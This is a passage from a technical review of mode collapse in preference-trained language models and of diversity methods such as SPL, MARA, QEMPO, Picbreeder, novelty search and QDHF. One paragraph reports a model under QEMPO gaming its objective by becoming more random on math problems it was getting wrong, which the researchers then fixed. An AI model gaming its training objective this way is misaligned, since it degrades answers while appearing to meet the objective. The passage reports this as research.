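| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 0.6% | 21.7% | 21.3% | 63.9% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 29.2% | 81.1% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 0.9% | 43.1% | 31.9% | 74.4% |

More varied answers help on hard problems with many attempts but reduce accuracy elsewhere. On the medium problems, plain DPO stays ahead even at 128 attempts. SPL beats the best token temperature by about 4 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and each lead requires a different α/β. The researchers sampled only 200 problems from each dataset, so a 4-point lead is fewer than ten problems. When they added min-p sampling, a filter that drops tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems. A developer who already uses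 such a filter has little reason to retrain with SPL to improve results on hard problems.

The winning settings also add much less diversity than is possible in theory. In the trip example, an α/β of 1.1 or 1.2 lowers the beach's share only from 98% to about 97%. Slocum and colleagues trained models at a ratio as high as 11, and their output did not become mostly nonsense, but its quality fell.

SPL helped calibration more, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Compared with the model before preference training, DPO increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, while SPL at higher global temperatures improved calibration at about the same accuracy.

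### When two good answers stay equally likely

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, look instead at the distribution that the reward, the reference model and the penalty define together. For any two answers, the exact solution gives

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

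Two answers are therefore equally likely only when

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β · [log π_ref(y₂) − log π_ref(y₁)]

For the two answers to end up equally likely, the one that the reference model gives less often needs a higher reward, by exactly β times the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. Equal rewards satisfy this only if the reference model also gives the two answers equally often. When β is small, a tiny difference in reward is enough to leave effectively one answer. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that an entropy bonus alone has this problem too, since it also turns differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. This fits the SPL table above, where the minority answer returns only when α is large.

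Their correction, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that every good answer meets the condition. It picks a good answer that the reference model gives often, the anchor, and raises the rewards of other good answers to match:

r′(y) = r(anchor) + β · [log π_ref(anchor) − log π_ref(y)]

If the anchor is nine times as likely as an equally good answer under the reference model, the bonus at β = 0.1 is only 0.22. In the four-answer trip example from the start of the report, a quality threshold of 0.5 for good answers gives A, B and C a third of the probability each. The mountain trip rises from 3.5% to 33%, while the poor city trip stays below 0.1%. SPL has no quality threshold, so a large α raises the probability of the city trip as well as the mountain trip.

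GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) independently supports the theory. It shows that KL-regularized training can exactly recover a target with two peaks if the reward is higher for outputs the reference model gives too rarely and lower for those it gives too often. So a KL penalty does not by itself force a model into one mode.

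Other researchers blame mode collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes the reverse KL divergence to a target, which penalizes a model much more for giving answers the target excludes than for leaving out answers the target includes. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes alternatives to the reverse KL divergence. But a model that matches its target exactly has zero divergence in either direction, and if the target has only one peak, so does the model. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that regularizing with the forward KL divergence defines a different target, which can be just as concentrated.

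Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and attribute the collapse to the expected reward, the first term of the objective. During training, the upward push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. If two good answers have the same advantage but one is slightly more common, that one gets the larger push and its lead grows. Their theorem covers training on reward alone, without a KL term. It also requires some answers to be worse than others, because when all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change.

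The remedy is to divide each reward by how often its answer appears in the current batch. In the idealized version, training then has a stable point where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. On a small grid with four equally good regions, the standard algorithm settled in one region, while the corrected version found all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional version of the grid, the distance fell by much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

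### Raters who prefer familiar text

These explanations take the raters' choices as given. Jiayi Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put the cause in the data instead. They argue that people like text that feels familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias and connect to findings in cognitive psychology. In their model, the reward that raters' choices reveal is the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

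r(y) = r_true(y) + b · log π_ref(y)

Putting this into the exact solution gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + b/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β). If the bias b is as large as β, the exponent on the reference model is 2, and a nine-to-one ratio between two equally good answers becomes 81 to one. Without the bias, it would stay at nine to one. Typicality bias therefore explains why preference training would narrow a model even when no answer is better than another, which the majority argument does not explain.

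They compared pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because clear writing is probably both more predictable and more helpful, and matching answers on correctness doesn't control for clarity.

Their remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but something closer to the range it learned in pre-training when asked for a distribution. In creative writing, this method made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. If their reasoning is right, much of the variety is still in the model, as Dierking and colleagues'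 steering tests also suggest.

The data account and the objective account are compatible, and an entropy bonus can counteract both effects. Under SPL, the exponent on the reference model becomes (β + b)/α, so setting α to β + b cancels the extra sharpening without correcting the ratings. Neither explains why the Olmo 3 models lost diversity before preference training.

### New ideas and new wordings

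If an entropy bonus, an adjusted reward or a better prompt can restore variety, a measure learned from similarity judgments may be unnecessary. The obvious reply is that entropy counts texts, and two texts can express the same idea. The entropy of a model's answers has two parts:

H(text) = H(kind) + H(text | kind)

The first part is variety among kinds of answer, and the second is variety of wording within each kind. SPL's bonus rewards the sum of the two. A model that gives one idea in 16 equally likely wordings has an entropy of log 16, or 2.77. A model that gives two equally likely ideas with one wording each has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, so its bonus is a quarter as large even though it gives more ideas.

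MARA has the same weakness because it gives every good text equal probability. If A, B and C all count as good, beaches get two thirds of the suggestions. Adding five rewordings of A raises that to seven eighths.

On math problems, the bonus leads trained models to vary more than their wording. Slocum and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of DPO's 128 final solutions to a problem repeated earlier ones. SPL produced 17% more unique solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH, and solved more of the hard problems. Rewording a wrong solution cannot make it right, so some of the new attempts must have differed in substance.

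*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures diversity of wording and meaning separately. It tests both SPL and its own method, QEMPO, which maximizes entropy while keeping the average reward at least as high as under RLHF. QEMPO's exact solution, π(y) ∝ exp(λ · r(y)), has no reference-model term. The table shows the change relative to standard preference training with a KL penalty. The diversity scores come from automatic metrics, and the quality scores come from GPT-4o ratings on the MT-Bench chat benchmark.

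| Model | Method | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SPL | +3.1 | +1.4 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | QEMPO | +3.8 | +1.4 | +0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SPL | +4.0 | +1.8 | −0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | QEMPO | +2.7 | +1.8 | +0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SPL | +4.2 | +2.9 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QEMPO | +3.4 | +0.9 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SPL | −2.7 | −0.3 | −1.09 |
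| Llama-3.1-8B | QEMPO | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.04 |

Diversity of meaning rose in seven of eight cases, so the claim that entropy adds only new wording is wrong. Diversity of wording rose more in all seven, as the objection predicts, but the two scores are on different scales, so their ratio means little. SPL also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where it reduced both kinds of diversity and lowered quality by more than a point. This is the strongest evidence against relying on SPL, although the comparison comes from researchers with a competing method.

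When Pan and colleagues used QEMPO in reinforcement learning on math problems, entropy jumped and reward fell sharply, because the model could improve its objective by becoming more random on problems it was getting wrong. They fixed this by applying the entropy term only to correct answers. The entropy bonus therefore depended on judging the quality of answers, though not their similarity.

The objection is harder to dismiss for open-ended text. Slocum and colleagues showcase SPL with two-sentence stories about a doctor, in which DPO keeps using the same name and gender while SPL varies them. Under NoveltyBench's standard, changing a character's name isn't enough to make a story different, and the Olmo 3 stories showed that wording can become more varied without the ideas doing so.

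Sinha and colleagues' correction runs into the same difficulty. It has to count how often each answer occurs, which is easy for grid squares and final answers to math problems. But with free text, every story in a batch is unique, so every reward gets the same multiplier and the correction does nothing unless someone decides which stories count as the same.

Dierking and colleagues' penalty acts directly on kinds of answer. They prove that a perspective included in the target keeps a positive share of the answers even as the ordinary KL penalty goes to zero, whereas under RLHF alone a lower-reward perspective vanishes. That share can still be very small if the reward gap is large.

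Slocum and colleagues suggest building measures of meaning into preference training, using embeddings or language-model judges. Both would stand in for human judgment. Neither they nor Pan and colleagues asked people whether the extra answers seemed different.

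## Picbreeder: people selecting from a branching population of images

Entropy bonuses, adjusted rewards and better prompts are all meant to get more variety out of a single model. Open-endedness researchers instead keep many candidates and let each one develop in its own direction. Their best-known experiment with people is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would reproduce. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes the site and its first three years.

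### How visitors bred images

Each Picbreeder image comes from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. Running it on every pixel draws the picture. Its nodes compute simple functions such as sine, which produces repetition, and the bell-shaped Gaussian, which produces symmetry because it has the same value at x and −x.

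A session works like this:

1. The site shows the user 15 images, which come either from small random networks or from altered copies of an image that someone has already published.
2. The user picks one or more that look interesting.
3. An algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) makes 15 new networks by combining the picks and changing them at random. It adjusts connection weights and occasionally adds a node or a connection, so the networks grow over time.
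4. The user repeats steps 2 and 3 until satisfied, then publishes one image.

Anyone can start a new session from a published image, which Secretan and colleagues call branching. The original stays on the site, so many people can evolve different images from it. Unlike a MAP-Elites archive, the gallery isn't divided into cells, and new images never replace old ones.

The site opened in August 2007. Three years later it had received over 85,000 visits and registered over 500 users. Registered users and anonymous visitors had published over 7,500 images, the product of more than 155,000 selections. The researchers made 827 of the images.

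People who breed images alone usually tire after 10 to 20 generations, and branching was meant to solve this problem. On Picbreeder, 88% of images branched from another image. The median image took 11 generations in its own session, but 135 counting its ancestors' sessions.

Longer ancestries made images more complex but didn't make people like them much more. The correlation between an image's total generations and its rating was only 0.09. Secretan and colleagues point out that 98% of the 763 top-rated images took more than 20 generations in total. Most other images did too.

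Human selection made a visible difference. When the researchers evolved networks for similar numbers of generations by selecting at random, the images had some structure but didn't resemble anything familiar. They judged this by eye.

### From a crescent to a skull

*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) traces the ancestry of one of the site's most celebrated images, a skull, over 74 generations. The skull's ancestors include images that look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and a pattern with eyes and a mouth came before anything that looked like a skull. The users who picked these images liked them for their own sake and were not trying to make a skull.

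Open-endedness researchers call such intermediate solutions stepping stones. A score for resemblance to a skull would rank the donut poorly.

A score for average appeal has a different problem, which is that it can eliminate an image one visitor loves. Suppose ten visitors rate the dish and a pleasant pattern from 1 to 5. One visitor gives the dish a 5 and the other nine give it a 1, so it averages 1.4. All ten give the pattern a 3. A search that keeps only the image with the highest average discards the dish and everything that could have come from it, whereas on Picbreeder one interested visitor was enough to continue a line of images.

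Secretan and colleagues' data offer some support for this argument. Top-rated images averaged 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for all images, so top-rated images were better starting points. But the 763 top-rated images had only about 280 top-rated children in total (0.37 × 763), so more than 60% of the top-rated images had parents outside the group or no parent at all.

That figure probably overstates how many good images came from unpopular parents. An image needed at least three ratings to qualify as top-rated, and the average image received 1.37, so many of the parents may have gone unrated. Neither paper gives ratings for the skull's ancestors, so we can only infer that an average would have discarded them.

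### Evolving the same images on purpose

Woolley and Stanley tested what happens when a published image becomes the goal. They chose six Picbreeder images and ran the same algorithm on the same kind of network, but replaced the human user with an automatic score. The score measured how closely an image matched the target in the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between neighboring pixels. They made 20 attempts at each target. Each attempt ran for up to 30,000 generations, with 150 networks per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

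| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations, original | Generations, re-evolved | Connections, original | Connections, re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | n/a | 12 | n/a |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | n/a | 75 | n/a |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | n/a | 57 | n/a |

The re-evolved figures are averages over the successful runs. Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the targets' complexity, but network size can't be the whole explanation, since the Warp has fewer connections than the Eye.

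Their main explanation is that the score rewards the wrong intermediate images. In the Eye's original lineage, the images from roughly the first seven generations look nothing like an eye. In the one successful re-evolution, the intermediate images resembled the target, and the search took 400 times as many generations. A more accurate similarity score would penalize the true ancestors even more. The score also rewards small local repairs, each of which adds structure to the network, so even the successful copies have bloated networks.

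The score can guide a search over a short distance. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the Simple image and left only its five weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They equate their threshold for success with an average error of 5.75%, but the formula as printed allows about 14%, and it gives the lower figure only if the error is not squared. The failures would be more striking under the looser threshold.

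The skull's lineage contains 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images, while each failed run evaluated 4.5 million. This comparison favors Picbreeder, because the researchers picked the skull as a target after it had appeared among thousands of other images. Even so, 155,000 selections from screens of 15 come to about 2.3 million images, still fewer than one failed run evaluated.

The results support the claim that if a good solution's ancestors don't resemble it, a search that selects for resemblance will tend to discard them. The experiment doesn't show that Picbreeder is better at finding a particular image. Woolley and Stanley say that re-evolving the skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, and that users who arrive with a specific target often find the site frustrating. Looking for anything interesting is easier than looking for one particular skull.

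The failed searches also maintained a population. NEAT normally groups networks by structural similarity to protect diversity, and Woolley and Stanley kept this feature on. Picbreeder did without it because its users' different tastes already kept the images varied. A varied population was therefore not enough for the searches to succeed when a single score decided which members reproduced. However, NEAT protected variety in the networks' structure, and networks with different structures can still produce similar images.

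### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search replaces the human user with a score for novelty: how far a candidate's behavior is from that of the most similar candidates found so far. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty search with objectives, gives the formula, which amounts to

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbors of x. Suppose the candidates are robots in a maze, and the distance is measured between the places where they stop. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 meters from its nearest neighbors scores 2. A robot that stops where three others already have scores 0.

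Novelty search helps in a deceptive maze, where the goal is just behind a wall but the route to it first leads away. A search that rewards closeness to the goal fills the dead end beside the wall with robots. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end once a few robots have reached it, so later robots spread into the rest of the maze and eventually find the goal. Woolley and Stanley report that novelty search solved such mazes more often and more quickly than an equivalent search for the objective, and with smaller networks. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its score is for guiding a search.

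Rewarding only novelty suits a maze because the walls limit where robots can stop, so robots that keep stopping in new places will eventually reach the goal. Text has no such limit, and a model rewarded this way could produce new gibberish forever. Picbreeder's users could ignore new images that were ugly blobs, and MAP-Elites handles the same problem by comparing quality within each cell.

Novelty search also needs someone to choose the distance, which is as hard for stories as choosing the features of an archive.

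### One branch per choice, or one score for everyone

Before Picbreeder, other projects had tried to combine many people's choices. Secretan and colleagues describe one, the Living Image Project, which also used NEAT to evolve pictures but had visitors vote on a shared population. A new generation appeared after every 300 votes. In 14 months, 8,346 votes produced 25 generations, only slightly more than the average of 20 in a single Picbreeder session. Visitors also had no way to coordinate, so votes for a face could cancel out votes for a landscape. The two sites differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

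A system by Szumlanski, Wu and Hughes is closer to RLHF. It combined users' votes into a single fitness function, which an algorithm then optimized. This spared the users a lot of work, but everyone's input went toward one objective.

RLHF likewise fits one reward to many people's choices, so a small majority for beach trips can lead the model to rarely suggest mountain trips. With branching, people who prefer mountains could develop mountain trips from the same starting suggestion without needing a majority. A careless choice would also do little harm, because it would add a poor branch without changing the others.

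However, an assistant usually has to give one answer, while Picbreeder let visitors look through thousands of images for ones they liked. To help them, it displayed average ratings and featured the top-rated images on its front page, next to a random selection that gave obscure images a chance. On average, 1.09 users branched from each top-rated image, compared with 0.27 for all images. Picbreeder used average ratings only to direct attention, not to decide which images to keep. A language-model system could similarly keep a varied set of answers and use a reward model only to choose which to show first.

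### Same image, different network

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, asked whether the way a search reaches an image affects the network that draws it. They rewrote three Picbreeder networks, which draw the skull, a butterfly and an apple, as standard layered networks that perform the same computations. They then randomized the weights and used gradient descent, the method that also trains language models, to train each network to reproduce its image. The reproduced images were effectively identical to the originals.

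This weakens the reading of Woolley and Stanley's experiment that direct optimization cannot reach the skull, since it can with a different optimizer and a suitable network. On the original evolved structure, all three attempts at gradient descent got stuck. But preference training uses gradient descent on large layered networks, so NEAT's failure to reach its targets is weak evidence about preference training.

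The bloated networks may be more relevant, because Kumar and colleagues also found disorder inside their successful copies. They drew each neuron's output as an image to see how the picture forms. In the evolved skull, symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape and to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves match only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches.

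In the evolved networks, changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, changing another makes it wink, and changing a third swings the apple's stem. In the network trained to produce the skull, changing a single weight only distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved networks' organization a unified factored representation and the trained network's a fractured entangled representation.

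Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that language models may differ in the same way, so a model's history could affect how easily small changes to it produce new and good answers. Their evidence about language models is mostly inconsistent behavior, such as GPT-3 adding up pencils correctly but not chickens, an error that GPT-4 does not make. Their image evidence comes from three successes out of thousands of Picbreeder images, and they judged the networks' organization largely by eye. They published every weight sweep, so readers can check the selection.

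They also don't know what made the evolved networks orderly. It could be the users' undirected choices, or the way NEAT starts with small networks and adds to them. Woolley and Stanley's copies were bloated even though NEAT produced them too, which favors the first explanation.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), however, reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions on such images, but only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity. In that case, a population is not strictly necessary, and the right architecture may partly substitute for one. The study did not test transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

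*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for a practical benefit by fine-tuning Picbreeder networks and conventionally trained ones in repeated cycles. It concludes that the Picbreeder networks better retain what they had learned. However, the networks also differ in size. The conventional ones have about 29,000 parameters, while fine-tuning changes only the original evolved connections in the Picbreeder networks, and this difference alone might reduce forgetting.

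### Obstacles to using the method for language

CPPNs make stepping stones unusually easy to find. Their functions tend to produce symmetry and repetition, and once a network draws a symmetric shape, later additions tend to be symmetric too. The skull needs only 57 connections. Picbreeder provides no evidence that similar chains of small changes link good stories or pieces of advice, or link different settings of a language model's weights.

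Selection by hand also depended on very few people. The ten most productive users, about 2% of those registered, published over half of the top-rated images. One user published more than 2,500 images, about a third of the whole collection. Most visitors only looked, so the variety on the site came from a much smaller range of tastes than its 85,000 visits would suggest. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports almost 10,000 images after seven years, so the last four years added fewer than 2,500.

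*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces the human selectors with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Each model can branch from a published image or start from scratch, and it publishes one image after 20 generations. But the prompt tells the models to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, which Picbreeder did not require of its users. Models with similar training may also favor similar images, in which case adding more of them would not create the disagreement that kept Picbreeder's lineages apart.

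Secretan and colleagues recorded what users picked but did not model what interested them, so the search could not continue without people. The picks would also be hard to use for learning a diversity measure, because the record doesn't show whether someone chose an image because it looked good or because it differed from the other 14. Ding and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking people only which images are more alike.

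## Quality Diversity through Human Feedback: learning axes of variation from similarity judgments

Ding and colleagues use such similarity judgments to learn the features of an archive. Their method, Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), makes the same assumption about diversity that RLHF makes about quality, which is that people can judge it in small comparisons even though they can't define it.

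### From answers to axes

QDHF works like this:

1. A feature extractor turns each solution into a list of numbers. For images, the extractor is CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a shared embedding space. It gives 512 numbers per image.
2. A linear projection reduces the list to two numbers. Each is a weighted sum of the features, and these weights are what the method learns.
3. An evaluator looks at three solutions and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first.
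4. Training adjusts the weights so that the solution the evaluator picked lies closer to the first than the other one does.
5. The two numbers become the axes of the archive that MAP-Elites fills.
6. At set points during the search, the evaluator answers new questions about solutions from the current archive. Training refits the weights, and the solutions move to their new cells.

Step 4 uses a triplet hinge loss. If z₁ is the projection of the first solution, z₂ that of the solution the evaluator picked and z₃ that of the other one, then

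loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between two projections and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the rejected solution is farther away than the picked one by at least m.

For example, a person says that trip A (a beach) is more like trip B (also a beach) than like trip E (a city). For simplicity, suppose there is only one axis and two features, which are whether the trip goes to the sea and how long the text is. A is (1, 0.2), B is (1, 0.9) and E is (0, 0.3). The margin is 0.2.

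| Weights (sea, length) | A | B | E | Distance A to B | Distance A to E | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An axis that measures length puts A next to E, because both texts are short. Equal weights give the right order, but by less than the margin, so training keeps adjusting the weights. An axis that ignores length has zero loss. The person's answer moved the axis from length to the sea, even though they never mentioned either.

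Ding and colleagues deliberately keep the projection to two dimensions. They argue that a small space forces the projection to keep only what helps predict the similarity judgments. It also keeps the archive manageable, since 50 intervals per axis make 2,500 cells with two axes and 6.25 million with four. But if readers tell stories apart in five independent ways, two axes will have to merge some of them.

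Step 6 refits the measure because a search starts from random solutions, which are mostly poor, and a measure fitted to those may miss the differences that matter among good ones. Ding and colleagues refit at the first iteration and again after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run. Each refit adds a quarter of the total answers to the loss and keeps the earlier ones. For comparison, they built QDHF-Base, which uses only answers about random solutions, all collected at the start, and never refits, much as developers often fit a reward model once before RLHF begins.

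*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also learns archive features from people's answers, but with a different question and loss.

### AURORA: learning features without asking anyone

*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes AURORA, the main baseline in these experiments. AURORA learns features from a robot's raw sensor data, such as camera images or the full path of an object the robot pushed. An encoder compresses the data to a few numbers, which serve as the features. The encoder can be principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, or an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct data after passing it through a narrow layer. Like QDHF, AURORA alternates between searching and refitting.

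This procedure does not distinguish large differences from important ones. If trip suggestions vary mostly in length, AURORA will sort them by length, and it does not use human judgments about which suggestions are more alike. Grillotti and Cully see the lack of such guidance as an advantage. A designer who chooses an object's end position as the feature will miss different ways of getting it there, and in their experiments AURORA found behaviors that differed in more respects than those found with hand-coded features.

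### A robot arm and a maze

Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on two tasks where the true diversity measure is known. In one, a simulated arm with ten joints moves in a plane. Solutions differ in where the hand ends up and score higher when the joint angles are more even. In the other, a simulated robot moves through a maze, and solutions differ in where it stops.

In both the arm and maze experiments, the similarity judgments were generated by a formula, not by people. Each judgment compared three solutions and picked whichever of the last two ended nearer to the first. The arm runs used 1,000 of these judgments and the maze runs used 200.

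To score each method, the researchers sorted its solutions into a second grid by true position and computed the QD score there. They did this once for all solutions found during the search and once for only those in the method's final archive. The table gives averages over 20 runs for the arm and 10 for the maze. The researchers tested four variants of AURORA, and the first row shows the best variant's result in each column.

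| Method | Arm, all solutions | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AURORA variant | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| QDHF-Base | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| MAP-Elites with the true measure | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Over all solutions, QDHF comes close to the true measure on both tasks. On the arm, it beats QDHF-Base by 18 points with the same number of answers, so the gain comes from asking about better solutions as they appear. This is the clearest evidence in the paper for refitting. On the maze, QDHF leads AURORA by only 2 points, about as much as the scores vary between runs.

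The final archives look much worse. QDHF's archive scores three quarters as high as the true measure's on the arm and about half as high on the maze, where it does no better than QDHF-Base or the best AURORA variant. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that QDHF "matches the efficacy" of hand-made measures on these benchmarks, which is true of all the solutions the search found but not of those it kept in the final archive.

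### Solutions the search found and then lost

A user of QDHF would get the final archive. Sorting every solution ever found by true position requires the true measure, and having that measure would make QDHF unnecessary.

QDHF finds many kinds of solution that its final archive doesn't keep. On the arm, its solutions reached 77.3% of the 2,500 true cells at some point, but the final archive covered only 59.9%, a loss of about 435 cells. On the maze, coverage fell from 51.3% to 27.2%, a loss of about 600 cells, or nearly half. When the learned axes put two solutions with different end positions in the same cell, the archive keeps only the better one.

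A rough measure can therefore be good enough for exploring, because the archive's members only have to differ enough that changed copies of them reach new places. The same measure can be too rough for storing the results, because the cells have to separate every kind of solution worth keeping.

The maze archive may be worse because its axes were learned from too few answers. Its features are the robot's x and y positions at each of 250 steps, so there are about 500 features and 1,000 weights for two axes, fitted to 200 answers. The arm has 20 features and 40 weights, fitted to 1,000 answers.

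The grid may also be at fault. Rotating a map doesn't change the distances on it, so similarity judgments can't determine the learned map's orientation. Ding and colleagues' plots show that QDHF learned a rotated version of the maze. A square turned by 45 degrees fills only half of the upright square that encloses it, which would leave about 1,250 cells for the whole maze. The area the arm can reach is roughly round, so rotation has little effect on how many cells it fills. If this is the main reason for the lost solutions, a finer grid would recover many of them without more similarity judgments.

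The grid may have hurt AURORA as well. Ding and colleagues ran every method on a MAP-Elites grid to make the comparison fair, but Grillotti and Cully deliberately designed AURORA without one, because nobody can predict the shape of a learned feature space. AURORA's archive has no cells and admits a solution if it is far enough from its nearest neighbor. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) explains that after each refit, AURORA empties the archive, adds the solutions back under their new features, and adjusts the required distance to keep the archive near a target size. AURORA did much better in other tests. Grillotti and Cully report results similar to those with hand-coded features, and *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found only a very small loss compared with MAP-Elites. QDHF's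 large lead on the arm therefore probably overstates how much worse it is to learn features without similarity judgments.

Both tasks also gave QDHF unusually helpful features. For the arm, the researchers computed the sine and cosine of each segment's direction, and the hand's position is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its segment's length. For the maze, the end position is the last two features. In both cases some linear projection reproduces the true measure exactly, and QDHF only has to learn its weights from the answers. AURORA received the same features but no information about which ones mattered, so the comparison shows that the answers carry useful information.

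Nobody knows whether any weighted sum of the numbers in a story's embedding matches the differences that readers notice. If the extractor leaves out a distinction, collecting more similarity judgments can't recover it. QDHF removes the need to define the axes by hand, but someone still has to choose the extractor.

### Wrong answers

The formula never makes a mistake, so Ding and colleagues also flipped some of its answers at random in the arm task.

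| Answers flipped | QD score, all solutions | QD score, final archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| 5% | 72.4 | 55.6 |
| 10% | 68.3 | 44.5 |
| 20% | 62.6 | 35.4 |

Here too, errors affect the archive more than the exploration. With a fifth of the answers wrong, the score for all solutions falls by 14% and the archive's by 37%. Ding and colleagues point out that QDHF at this noise level still beats QDHF-Base and AURORA with perfect answers. This is true on average, but QDHF's lead over QDHF-Base in the final archive is 3.6 points, and its own score varies by about 10 points between runs.

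Random flips are not much like human errors. People mostly disagree about close calls, and getting one of those wrong should distort the axes less than calling two obviously different solutions alike. But people can also err in the same direction. If most raters judge pictures by color and overlook composition, collecting more answers will only reinforce the projection's emphasis on color. The arm experiment doesn't measure how often people agree on similarity.

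In the arm experiments, the QD score and the projection's accuracy at predicting answers held back from training both rose as the number of answers grew. A developer without a true measure can still compute that accuracy, and can stop collecting answers once it levels off.

### DreamSim and the NIGHTS dataset

In the last experiment, Ding and colleagues used images, for which there is no true measure of diversity. The image runs used 10,000 similarity judgments. At five seconds each, these would take a person about 14 hours, so the researchers used the DreamSim model instead.

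DreamSim is itself a learned measure of similarity. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, fitted it to NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments. They generated 100,000 triplets of pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. All three pictures in a triplet came from the same prompt, such as "an image of a" followed by a category, so they differed in pose, color, layout or the number of objects but not in subject. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk said which of two pictures was more like the third, the reference. The researchers discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of workers who failed a check question in which one option was identical to the reference.

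The researchers collected judgments in ten rounds and kept a triplet only as long as everyone agreed on it. This left 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes. The filter suits their aim of collecting quick judgments that everyone shares, but it also means that four fifths of the original triplets are missing, presumably most of them because people disagreed.

To build DreamSim, Fu and colleagues combined three existing vision networks and fine-tuned them using the same kind of hinge loss as QDHF, with a margin of 0.05. Fine-tuning raised the combination's agreement with people on held-out triplets from 90.8% to 96.2%. Human answers thus removed more than half of the errors of a good off-the-shelf embedding, which is direct evidence that they can improve a diversity measure. Both figures are for triplets on which everyone agreed, so we can infer little from them about harder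 ones.

Fine-tuning on NIGHTS improved the networks' agreement with people about small distortions such as blur, but reduced their agreement on THINGS, a dataset of judgments about concepts, such as whether a kitchen is more like a giraffe or a beach. Fu and colleagues suggest that people who judge quickly go by appearance rather than category. A measure learned from similarity judgments therefore depends on what the raters attended to. The instructions to raters would matter a great deal for text, where wording and meaning can diverge.

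### More varied pictures from the same model

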